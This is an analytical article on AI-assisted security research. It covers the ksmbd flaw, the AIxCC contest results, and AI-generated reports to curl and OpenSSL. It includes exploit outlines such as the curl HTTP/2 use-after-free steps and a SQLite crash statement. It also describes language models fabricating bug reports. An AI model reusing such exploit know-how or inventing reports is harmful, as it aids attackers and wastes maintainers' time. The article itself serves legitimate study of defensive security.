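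Neither of Heelan's flaws is among the 23. The Kerberos flaw is missing because Doyensec left Kerberos out as impractical to fuzz. The logoff flaw is a better test of what fuzzing can do. Doyensec reused one login state and got the most stable results from a single process. Syzkaller still ran requests in parallel, however, and the researchers concluded that they had missed no use-after-free for lack of parallelism. The logoff flaw's absence suggests either that their setup seldom created a session with two busy connections or that the requests never ran with the timing needed to trigger the flaw.

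Doyensec also tried KCSAN, a tool that looks for unsynchronised memory access directly instead of waiting for a crash. It produced many false positives and reports about unrelated parts of the kernel. These results support the view that o3 found a flaw that a well-built fuzzer had trouble finding, but they don't show that fuzzers can't find such flaws. One of Doyensec's own use-after-free finds, in ksmbd's code for remote procedure calls, was fixed in the same batch as the logoff flaw.

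### Scores from 4.7 to 8.8

Heelan's title calls the flaw "remote", but NVD's vector, which it published after the entry had stood for months without one, gives local access and a score of 7.8. The other answers in that vector are low attack complexity, low privileges required, no user interaction, unchanged scope and high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. With those values, the CVSS formula gives:

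- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83
- Base score = 5.87 + 1.83 = 7.70, or 7.71 before the parts are rounded, which rounds up to 7.8

CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), an entry by Croatia's national computer emergency team, lists the same two parts as 5.9 and 1.8. Changing only the attack vector to network replaces 0.55 with 0.85:

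- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84
- Base score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8

Both scores are in circulation, along with a much lower one. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* page sets three assessments side by side:

| Scorer | Access | Complexity | Losses | Impact | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | Local | High | Availability only | 3.60 | 1.05 | 4.7 (medium) |
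| NVD | Local | Low | All three | 5.87 | 1.83 | 7.8 (high) |
| cve.org | Network | Low | All three | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 (high) |

Red Hat gives the flaw a medium score but labels its severity low in its tracking entry, *CVE-2025-37899 kernel* (2025). Oracle's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) also rates it low, with a score of 4.7, but this is probably not an independent assessment, since the page has the same vector and the same note about preliminary scores as Red Hat's. OpenCVE's *ksmbd* (2025) records a first score of 5.5, for a local attack of low complexity that only crashes the machine.

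None of these vectors fits the flaw well. "Local" is hard to justify for a server that receives its requests over a network, so Heelan and cve.org are right on that point. All three scorers agree that the attacker needs some existing access, so "remote" in the title doesn't mean that a stranger can attack without logging in. Red Hat has the better case on complexity, since the attacker must win a race whose timing depends partly on the server. The Zero Day Initiative (2025) chose network access and high complexity for CVE-2025-38561, a different race in ksmbd's login code.

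The same two choices here would give 7.5 if the attacker can take over the kernel, and 5.3 if the attacker can only crash it. The remaining disagreement is therefore about what an attacker can do with the freed memory. Under CVSS, scorers should assume a reasonable worst case, which favours 7.5. A narrow race window also doesn't guarantee safety. Project Zero (2022) describes hitting a very small race in another part of Linux about 30% of the time, after the researcher tuned the test for one machine. However, that was a local attack, and he stopped short of a full exploit. A remote attacker has less control over timing.

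None of these scores reflects how few people run ksmbd. Hrvoje Mišetić writes in *CVE-2023-0210* that the server first appeared in Linux 5.15 and that most distributions either don't build it into their kernels or don't enable it by default. According to The Stack, ksmbd's developers meant it to extend Samba and make tuning for Linux easier, including on smaller devices. A company with ordinary Linux servers is therefore unlikely to be exposed unless somebody there chose to run ksmbd. Makers of storage devices are more plausible users, but I know of no count of how many use it.

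Some ksmbd users waited months for the fix. Nazar Kalashnikov posted it for the long-term 6.1 kernel in November 2025, about seven months after French committed the original. One person close to ksmbd's development had told The Stack that users needn't worry too much because fixes reached the long-term kernels quickly.

### No published exploit

Nobody appears to have published a working exploit for CVE-2025-37899, though vulnerability databases disagree. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) labels it "Exploit Available" based on two public references, but estimates the likelihood of exploitation at 0.05%. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) lists 17 public repositories under proofs of concept and exploits, but marks the flaw as not remotely exploitable. VulDB's *Linux Kernel up to 6.12.27/6.14.5/6.15-rc4 ksmbd smb2_sess_setup use after free* states that no exploit is available.

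Much of the contradiction comes from what the repositories contain. Heelan's repository, listed as a *CVE-2025-37899 PoC*, contains the prompts and sample reports behind his post but no attack code. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-37899* page classifies entries it examined as write-ups. The page's machine-written summary of one entry describes a flaw in Ollama, an unrelated program for running language models. A count of "exploits" in such databases may only reflect how widely people discussed a flaw.

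An exploit for a different ksmbd flaw gives some idea of the work involved. Doyensec used fuzzing to find CVE-2025-37947, a write past the end of a buffer that doesn't depend on winning a race. A later Doyensec article described an exploit for it that gives a local user control of an Ubuntu 22.04 machine. The exploit needs a login, a writable shared folder and a module that is off by default, and the researchers ran out of time to attempt a remote version. Memory errors in ksmbd can be exploitable, but this one was a considerably easier starting point than the logoff race.

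### Finding it again, and finding others

In August 2025 the pseudonymous researcher noperator described, in *slice*, a more reliable way to find the Kerberos flaw. He first used CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for patterns, to list 1,722 places where ksmbd frees memory and may use it later. Limiting the length of the call chain reduced these to 217, GPT-5 mini cut them to 9, and the larger GPT-5 left only the Kerberos flaw. The method found the flaw in all 10 consecutive runs, at an average cost of $3.35 each. One run also reported a second possible flaw, which noperator had not yet checked.

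Comparing this 10 out of 10 with o3's 8 out of 100 is unfair to o3. noperator knew the answer while he was building the method, and he widened his query until it included the known flaw. GPT-5 then judged short lists of suspicious places, whereas o3 had to find the suspicious place in thousands of lines. The method may also be less suited to the logoff flaw, because it looks for a chain of function calls linking the free to the later use, and in the logoff race the free and the use happen in separate threads. noperator did not report a test on that flaw.

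Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, argues in *Needles and haystacks* that finding a known flaw again means little unless one knows how many false positives came with it. noperator gives those figures for this one flaw, and they suggest that better filtering can remove many of the false positives that Heelan had to read through. They don't show how many unknown flaws the method would find.

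Stronger evidence that newer models can discover flaws in ksmbd came in 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to find five vulnerabilities, one of them 23 years old, in ksmbd and three other parts of the Linux kernel. Developers have fixed all five in the stable kernel. Heelan gave o3 one fixed block of text, whereas an agent can search the code, form a hypothesis and try to confirm it.

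## The real flaws found during DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Heelan chose the program, the type of flaw and the code that o3 would read, but the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) required teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. The organisers planted flaws in the code to measure how many the systems found, but the systems also found some that nobody had planted.

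### How the contest worked

Forty-two teams entered, and seven qualified at a semifinal in August 2024 for the final a year later. The fullest account, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, draws on the organisers' database and the teams' published code. This is a different group from the one that compared CVSS scores. It is not fully independent, since it includes Taesoo Kim of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped organise the contest.

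In the final, each system ran unattended for about 143 hours and could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers added flaws to real projects, writing most of them by hand and modelling them on flaws that developers had already fixed. One project was curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), its lead developer recounts looking at the planted code. Some tasks covered a project's whole code, while others covered a recent change, much like the changes Google's team gave Big Sleep. A few tasks contained no planted flaw and served only as places to look for real ones.

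Every scored task came with fuzzing harnesses in OSS-Fuzz's format. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made a harness crash or set off a sanitizer. A crashing input earned up to two points and a patch up to six. A system earned nothing for correctly describing a flaw it couldn't trigger, though it could still submit a patch.

This rule is good at excluding imaginary flaws, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could use a real one. In his award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, DARPA programme manager Andrew Carney adapted a line by the magician Teller to suggest that a vulnerability is sometimes just a bug that somebody has spent an unreasonable amount of time on. Contestants didn't have to spend that time, so what DARPA called vulnerabilities were reproducible crashes of unknown value to an attacker.

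The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws in the final and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. In the semifinal, the systems had found 22 of 59.

### The SQLite crash of 2024

DARPA (2024) announced that competitors had found one flaw in the semifinal that had not been planted. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built the system that found it, in SQLite. In *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, the team explains the flaw.

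The flaw is in FTS5, SQLite's text-search extension. One of its options splits text into overlapping groups of three characters so that users can search for parts of words. Users adjust this option with pairs of names and values, such as `case_sensitive 1`. The error arises when a value is missing:

1. SQLite keeps the names and values in one list, and a function goes through it two entries at a time.
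2. If the user gives a name without a value, the function still reads the entry after the name, which is one place past the end of the list.
3. SQLite has reserved more memory than the list needs and filled it with zeros, so the function reads a zero where it expects an address.
4. The function follows this null pointer and the program crashes.

One SQL statement triggers the bug: `CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');`. An attacker would need to be able to run their own SQL, and the result would be a crash. Team Atlanta conceded that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. SQLite's developers described their fix as "Improved robustness" in handling these settings, which suggests they did not consider the bug dangerous. The contest awarded no points for it. The team reported the bug through SQLite's usual process, and the developers fixed it in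 the development version, according to a mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2024).

Team Atlanta's system also wrote a patch, which took about 15 minutes including tests. The patch stops the crash by checking that a value exists before reading it. SQLite's developers instead stopped the crash by changing the loop to reject any incomplete pair. They added the same check to two similar functions that already had a check, and later removed the additions.

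The crash is minor, but Google Project Zero says it inspired the team to test Big Sleep on SQLite, where it found the more serious memory error described earlier.

### Why the final's totals differ

On 8 August 2025 DARPA announced that the finalists had found 18 real, unplanted flaws, 6 in C code and 12 in Java. Every team had found at least one. One of the C flaws, which Carney labels a "replay", was in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux computers. Its maintainers had found and fixed the flaw independently. The systems produced 11 patches for the unplanted flaws, all of them in Java, and three of the patches came without an input that crashes the program.

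Zhang and colleagues count 25 unplanted flaws, 10 in C and 15 in Java, across 10 projects, with patches for 12 of them. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges security reviews, handled the reporting to maintainers. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that OSTIF counted 27 flaws. OSTIF hired the security firm Ada Logics to check the candidates before maintainers saw them, and Ada Logics reproduced all 27.

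Nobody has published an explanation of why the three totals differ, but two causes seem likely. DARPA announced its figure before disclosure was complete, and Carney promised in the slides to give more information afterwards. The others had months to examine the data.

The other likely cause is that people can group crashes differently. If six inputs crash a program in six places, there may be six flaws or one flaw with six symptoms. This problem arose even with the contest's planted flaws. Five of them, in the proxy program shadowsocks-libev, were the same mistake at different lines of one function, and several systems treated them as one. Nine of the 25 unplanted flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list are in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, and six of those nine have the same type of crash. A maintainer who traced several of the six to one cause would count fewer flaws.

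### Which findings were security problems

A crash that Ada Logics could reproduce was real but didn't necessarily endanger anyone. Woeste gives several reasons why some of the 27 fell short. In some cases, developers had changed the code between the contest and the check. OSS-Fuzz had found one of the flaws before the contest, but the project had not yet fixed it.

Other findings were outside the project's threat model. The developers of Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, warn users to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents". Java raises an exception when something goes wrong, and a program can catch it and carry on. POI's developers leave it to the programs that use the library to handle malformed files, and don't treat a file that causes an exception as a security flaw. That position is reasonable if developers read the warning, but an uploaded malicious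 spreadsheet could take down a web service whose developers missed it.

Woeste doesn't say how many of the 27 were left after these exclusions. She names six affected projects, which account for only 10 of the 25 flaws in Zhang and colleagues' data. Her list omits PDFBox, POI, systemd and the network analyser Wireshark. If she listed only projects with something left to report, more than half of the findings were excluded, but this is a guess.

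The types of crash are firmer evidence about severity. Zhang and colleagues withheld the details of the flaws but published how each one showed itself:

| Type of crash | C | Java | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow (too many nested function calls) | 0 | 8 | The program stops, or catches the error |
| Out of memory | 0 | 6 | The program stops or slows down |
| Signed integer overflow | 4 | 0 | A wrong number, dangerous if the program uses it as a size or position |
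| Buffer overflow | 2 | 0 | An illegal read or write of memory |
| Abort | 2 | 0 | The program stops itself |
| Segmentation fault | 1 | 0 | The program stops after using an invalid address |
| Memory leak | 1 | 0 | The program gradually uses up memory |
| Class not found | 0 | 1 | The program fails to load a component |

Fourteen of the 15 Java findings exhaust some resource. A Java stack overflow, unlike an out-of-bounds write, can't damage memory because Java's runtime stops the program first. Such a flaw can take a service offline, but it doesn't let the attacker read data or run code. Its CVSS score can reach 7.5 if anyone on the internet can send the file that triggers it.

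The two buffer overflows, in curl and Wireshark, are the most worrying entries. Wireshark decodes network traffic, so an attacker might be able to reach a flaw in it by sending a packet across a monitored network. But the published label covers reads as well as writes and doesn't indicate how much control an attacker would have. None of the 25 entries came with an exploit. The final uncovered many real bugs in well-known software, but the public evidence doesn't establish that any was severe.

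### What the language models added to fuzzing

All seven systems combined language models with conventional fuzzers, so the language models did not necessarily find every flaw the systems found. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues ran conventional fuzzers on the planted flaws. They used only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, ran each one three times on 16 processor cores for up to six hours per run, and counted a flaw if any run found it. Each harness therefore got up to 288 CPU-hours, about twice what Google's team used when trying to find the SQLite flaw with AFL.

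The fuzzers alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java inputs tend to have stricter formats, and many of the planted Java flaws made the program run slowly or use too much memory, which fuzzers detect poorly. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy, to test patching.

The teams' systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzers missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. To reach some of these flaws, a program must first decompress or decode its input. A language model can read the code, work out what input the program requires and write a short script that produces it. Other flaws could be reached only with input that matched a text pattern. No system found two planted flaws in curl that required the input to pass through encryption or similar arithmetic. The researchers attribute this to the models' repeated errors in working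 out these steps.

The researchers attribute most of the advantage over fuzzing to language models. Their best evidence is FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth. Apart from running fuzzers in parallel, it relied entirely on models to produce crashing inputs, and it found several flaws that the baseline missed.

However, 22 is probably somewhat too high a measure of the models' contribution. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that gave the systems a recent code change to examine, a hint the baseline fuzzers didn't have. A directed fuzzer, which steers its inputs towards chosen lines of code, would have been a fairer comparison, and two of the teams used one. Five teams also brought sample inputs from earlier fuzzing, which can help a fuzzer even without a model.

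The study had no baseline for the unplanted flaws, so it can't show whether ordinary fuzzing would have found them. The indirect evidence is mixed. Two teams, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, concentrated on fuzzing and used models to support it, and each found at least one unplanted flaw. Woeste says some projects fixed bugs before OSTIF could report them. She thinks this was probably because the teams had already given the projects their fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs again. If she is right, a new harness was enough to find those flaws.

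According to Carney's slides, Theori, which finished third, found the most unplanted flaws in Java. Theori says its system can go from code to a crashing input without fuzzing, but the system also ran fuzzers. Zhang and colleagues warn that the contest's records are too incomplete to show which technique found a particular flaw.

It is also uncertain how long each project had been fuzzed before the contest. The organisers worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add projects that the service did not yet cover. Flaws in those projects had not gone undetected through years of continuous testing, but flaws in curl or systemd are more likely to have done so.

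The systems could probably have found more flaws than they did in the contest. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems, which finished second and third, stopped working partway through, and Team Atlanta's did not run on any of the POI tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied only basic techniques, but reliably, would have finished in the top three.

### What the finalists found afterwards

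After the final, the teams turned their systems on ordinary open-source projects. These later finds are more informative about severity and novelty, since maintainers had to judge them. The totals so far are:

| Finder | Flaws reported | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
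| All finalists, paid follow-up | 83 | More than 30 | Not published | Not published |

FuzzingBrain published its list in February 2026, after about five months of work. It gives the language model a narrower job than Heelan gave o3. The model studies a project, picks out functions that handle untrusted data and writes fuzzing harnesses for them. Conventional fuzzers then run the harnesses, typically for 20 hours or more. In most of these cases, therefore, the model let fuzzers reach code they had not been reaching, and the fuzzers found the flaws.

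The team then checks each crash, because a harness can crash a healthy library by calling it in a way that no real program would. It asks whether the harness is correct, uses the library properly and starts from a realistic entry point. The team puts its false-positive rate below 5%. Maintainers had confirmed 69% of the reports, and some of the others were still waiting for an answer. Five reports to BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, had not yet led to a fix.

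FuzzingBrain scored its own finds, rating 4 critical, 18 high, 32 medium and 3 low, and leaving 5 unrated. Several are in widely used software. simdutf, a text-conversion library that the JavaScript platform Node.js uses, had a memory error in a function with "safe" in its name, and its maintainers released a fix. The team also found a stack memory error in OpenLDAP, which many companies use to manage logins. That flaw requires a malicious data file, and the team acknowledges that it matters mainly where an organisation imports such files from people it doesn't trust.

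Other entries are much weaker. Two of the six bugs found in the printing system CUPS are in functions called `fuzz_array` and `fuzz_ppd_gen_conflicts`. Judging by the names, these are errors in test programs, which no attacker could reach. Another entry is a crash when the network tool Tcpreplay saves its options, which sounds like a bug that users can only trigger on themselves. Maintainers may be glad to fix such bugs, but counting them as vulnerabilities inflates the total. The list also contains a few logic errors, including an authentication bypass in curl.

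Team Atlanta found its 25 flaws with OSS-CRS, a framework for running the contest's systems on any project that OSS-Fuzz can test. They include flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, and in U-Boot, which starts up many embedded devices. Woeste reports that maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight, for which fixes were in progress. These 17 confirmed flaws are 68% of the total, almost the same share as FuzzingBrain's. She also credits 42-b3yond-6ug with 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 in other programs, but doesn't say how many of these flaws maintainers had accepted.

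A person still needs to check the fixes that the systems write. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 machine-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated test. Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem in the contest's code, where one patch to libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The 36 and 9 fixes in the table are more reliable because the projects' own developers accepted them.

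The largest figure is the least documented. In August 2025 DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who applied their systems to important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme ended in March 2026 with a total of 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, some of them commercial. The affected software included Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. The outlet interviewed Carney, so the number may well come from DARPA, but DARPA does not appear to have published the figure or a list of the flaws. Without a list, outsiders can't check how many the maintainers confirmed, how severe they were or whether they were new.

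Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA limited awards to $10,000 per project for each team and gave out $830,000 in total. That would take at least 83 awards, which is oddly the same as the number of flaws. DARPA may have paid $10,000 for each flaw and the outlet misdescribed the limit, or 83 may be a count of awards rather than flaws. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and followed their dealings with maintainers, so someone other than the teams looked at the work.

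These totals should not be added together, because FuzzingBrain did most of its work while the paid programme was running and some of its finds may be among the 83. Carney also told Cybersecurity Dive about flaws that Team Atlanta found in U-Boot and 42-b3yond-6ug found in the Linux kernel. He said the kernel flaws could have let attackers cripple devices that are common in critical infrastructure. That would make them more serious than almost anything from the final, but he gave no identifiers or scores.

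## What the maintainers of curl and OpenSSL recorded

Many of the totals from the AI Cyber Challenge teams rest on the finders' own ratings. The open-source projects curl and OpenSSL allow a stricter check because their maintainers publish their own verdicts. curl transfers data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Programs use the OpenSSL library to encrypt their connections. Developers and outside experts have reviewed and fuzzed both projects for years.

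Both projects rate severity in four levels, from low to critical, and neither bases its rating on CVSS. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, says the project never publishes CVSS scores because its maintainers don't think they can do so well. Every accepted vulnerability requires an advisory, a CVE and a fix, so tired maintainers have a reason to call a borderline case an ordinary bug. However, Stenberg notes that reporters can appeal within the CVE programme if a project refuses an identifier for a real vulnerability.

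### Invented reports and the end of curl's bounty

For more than six years curl paid rewards for vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform. In spring 2025 Stenberg counted the results so far. Of 520 reports, 78 (15%) described vulnerabilities, 104 (20%) described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, and he had marked 11 (2%) as "AI slop", meaning text that a language model had made up. Most of the other 327 were wrong in some other way, so curl was receiving many bad reports before people had language models to help write them.

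Invented reports then became more common. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that they made up about 20% of that year's submissions, and that only about 5% of submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In later slides, Stenberg put the invented share at 30–70% and said the exact rate was hard to assess.

In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examined one such report. The function it identified as faulty did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session and memory contents it quoted were made up. He also kept a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*. Its first entry, marked critical, claimed that code changes for a real curl vulnerability had leaked onto the internet.

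A report like this takes little effort to produce, but somebody who knows the code has to disprove it. According to Stenberg, seven experienced maintainers handled curl's reports, and one of them usually replied within an hour. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes how he tried to deter such reports. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. curl ended the rewards and left HackerOne on 1 February 2026.

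curl returned to HackerOne in March, and the reports had changed. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but that invented reports were no longer a problem. The share that described real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, slightly above its level before the flood.

Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were submitting anything that might pay. The language models had also improved, and reports to the Linux kernel's security list suggest that this mattered more. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle those reports, as saying that the list received two or three a week about two years earlier and roughly ten a week during 2025, with AI slop making up the increase. In 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, and most were correct. The kernel list pays no rewards, so ending a bounty can't explain the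 improvement there.

Google's experience suggests the opposite. According to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*, Google stopped taking submissions to its bounty for open-source software on 1 October 2026, after a sharp rise in invalid and irrelevant reports, many apparently AI-generated. It plans to reassess the programme in early 2027. Google was still paying for reports, so money probably does attract bad ones even when the tools are good. However, Google has not published what share of the reports was invalid, and "invalid" might include accurate reports of harmless bugs.

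Better reports did not make curl's work easier. *curl's Summer of Bliss* (Pinggy, 2026) describes how the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026 so that the team could rest.

### What AI code analysers found in curl

From around the second half of 2025, while strangers were sending Stenberg invented reports, curl also received good ones from AI code analysers made by the security firms AISLE and ZeroPath, and later from OpenAI's Codex Security. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl up 2026 summary* that these tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities that received CVEs. Most of the findings were therefore real, but only about one in 20 was a vulnerability.

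Stenberg considers these tools much better than older code analysers, and his reasons help to explain why earlier testing missed the flaws. Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can detect when a comment doesn't match what the code does, compare the code with the specification of a network protocol or with the way another library is meant to be used, and read code for platforms on which curl's developers can't run their usual analysers.

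Later figures support this explanation. By November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg judged that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14, or 17%. The other 67 were familiar kinds of error, but mostly ones that a fuzzer looking for illegal memory access would not detect. In May he wrote that no AI had yet reported a novel kind of curl vulnerability, but that AI tools found more instances of familiar mistakes than any earlier tools had.

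By autumn 2026, AISLE's engineers had found 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group, and had written dozens of changes to curl's code.

### Five "confirmed" flaws from Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so capable of finding security flaws that it first gave access only to selected organisations. A Linux Foundation project offered Stenberg access, but he never received it. Somebody who already had the model scanned curl for him instead, and he received the report on 6 May.

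The scan covered 178,000 lines of code. Several instances of the model read files in parallel, and the main session rechecked each suspected flaw against the source before recording it. The model also searched for variants of curl's past vulnerabilities, as Big Sleep did with SQLite. The report predicted that the scan would find little in curl's most heavily used code, such as the handling of ordinary web requests. It listed no problems there and no memory-safety flaws anywhere in curl.

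The report did list five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the label amusing, since the model had done the confirming. curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one:

- Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already describes the behaviour in question.
- One was an ordinary bug.
- One was a vulnerability, which the team rated low and scheduled for disclosure with the next release in late June.

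The same report described about 20 other bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among them. Mythos was therefore accurate about whether the code had an error but poor at judging whether the error mattered to security. Knowing the documented behavior would have settled three of the five cases.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools. The comparison was not quite fair to Mythos, as he partly acknowledged, because AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already scanned curl, and each fix left fewer easy flaws to find. The comparison also relied on a single scan of one project.

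Curl still had many flaws beyond those on the short list. In late May Stenberg had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. By mid-June there were 18, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Other people found nearly all of them, and since most curl code is years old, many of these flaws were probably there when Mythos analyzed it. In September AISLE announced six more curl vulnerabilities under a headline claiming that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none. AISLE sells a competing product, but curl's maintainers fixed all six.

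### Real bugs that were not vulnerabilities

Mythos's difficulty in telling bugs from vulnerabilities was typical of the whole year. In early June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and found 22 issues, of which curl was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. In one week in April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, and several of the others stemmed from unclear documentation, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

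The largest batch came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects that ask to take part. curl enrolled in late October 2026 and on 5 November received an email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated one medium and the other 44 low, so it was not exaggerating their severity as earlier bounty hunters had by marking everything critical. Each finding came with a program to reproduce it, and many came with a suggested fix.

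Stenberg reports the maintainers' verdicts on all 45 findings. They accepted five as vulnerabilities and rated them all low, including the one that Anthropic had called medium. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The change suggested in the remaining finding would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

Forty-one of the 45 findings identified real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities, and none was serious. The number of vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. It might have accepted more of the other 36 a year earlier. Stenberg still thought the reports were "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

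His October talk included charts of how many reports turned out to be vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs or inventions. His posts give these figures:

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, first six years (520 reports) | 15% | 20% | 2% |
| First half of 2025 | About 5% | Not given | About 20% |
| Spring 2026 | 15–16% | Much higher than before | No longer a problem |
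| 2026 up to November | Above 11% | About 43% | Practically none |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 (45 findings) | 11% | 80% | None, but 9% were wrong or not bugs |

If the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities stayed near 15%, nearly three in five of the 2026 reports to curl identified some real problem, compared with about one in three during the bounty's first six years. Language models have made the reports more accurate, but the share that were vulnerabilities hardly changed between the two periods. The number of reports has also grown several times over, which is why curl expected to publish a record number of CVEs in 2026.

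Many of the ordinary bugs occur only in very rare circumstances. libcurl has many options, and a model can generate a sequence of calls that no real application makes. Some of these sequences would fail every time, so any developer who wrote one would notice at once. Stenberg says the tools mostly find problems no user has ever run into. He considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the dismissals could be appealed, and someone else would then issue the CVEs.

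Since 26 October 2026, curl has instead asked reporters to submit anything below high severity in public, where outsiders can help assess it. Attackers then learn of these flaws before a fixed release exists. Stenberg accepts that drawback because the flaws aren't terrible, and because over 90% of recent submissions could quickly be judged below high severity.

### CVE-2026-92392, a serious flaw in curl

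In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, a use-after-free that lets a malicious server run its own code on the machine of a user who uploads a file to it. She found it with OSS Scanner before curl enrolled in the service.

The flaw involves HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol that carries several transfers over one connection. libcurl keeps a record of each transfer, called an easy handle, and a multi handle that manages the whole group. Stenberg explains the attack, which goes roughly as follows:

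1. curl starts uploading a file to the attacker's server over HTTP/2.
2. The server tells curl to pause, sends part of a response, and then cancels the transfer without closing the connection.
3. libcurl shuts the transfer down but keeps a pointer to its easy handle.
4. The application frees the easy handle and then closes the multi handle.
5. During the closing, libcurl follows the old pointer. It sends the server a request that reveals memory addresses on the victim's machine, and it stores the server's reply in the memory that the easy handle used to occupy.
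6. libcurl looks in that memory for the address of a function to call. The server has just written the address there, so libcurl runs the attacker's code.

An attacker often needs a second flaw to learn an address, but the leak in step 5 makes that unnecessary. Tong's report included a Docker image, a packaged test system that others can use to reproduce the problem.

An attack on a real victim would be much harder. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker has to know the victim's type of processor, and the program has to reserve memory in a particular pattern that differs between Linux distributions and applications. The attacker also has only about 23 bytes for the payload. curl's team thought a crash was the most likely result, so they rated the flaw high instead of critical. They confirmed the flaw within hours, on 15 September, and shortened their eight-week release cycle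 by two weeks to release the fix.

The Mythos scan in May had listed HTTP/2 among the code it covered and reported no memory-safety flaws. If the error was already present in May, the model missed it. Four months later, an Anthropic researcher using a newer service found the worst curl flaw in almost three years. Stenberg was right in May that most AI finds were minor, but his judgement would have been a poor basis for predicting what the next scan might find.

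### An OpenSSL flaw and the harness that found it

In OpenSSL's first well-known case, a conventional fuzzer found the flaw using a test harness written by a language model. Google had been using language models to write new harnesses for projects in OSS-Fuzz. In September 2024 one of them led to the discovery of CVE-2024-9143, an out-of-bounds read or write in OpenSSL's code for a rarely used family of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind much modern encryption. The error occurs if a program accepts an invalid description of the curve from an attacker.

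Google believed that the flaw had existed for about two decades and that human-written harnesses could not have found it. The model helped by calling the code in a way no existing harness did. FuzzingBrain later used the same principle.

OpenSSL rated the flaw low severity because its developers knew of no protocol that would pass such a curve description to the affected functions. The protocols they knew of either allow only a fixed list of standard curves or use a format that can't express the harmful values. The flaw was old and the existing harnesses could not reach it, but it probably endangered nobody.

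### The 12 OpenSSL flaws of January 2026

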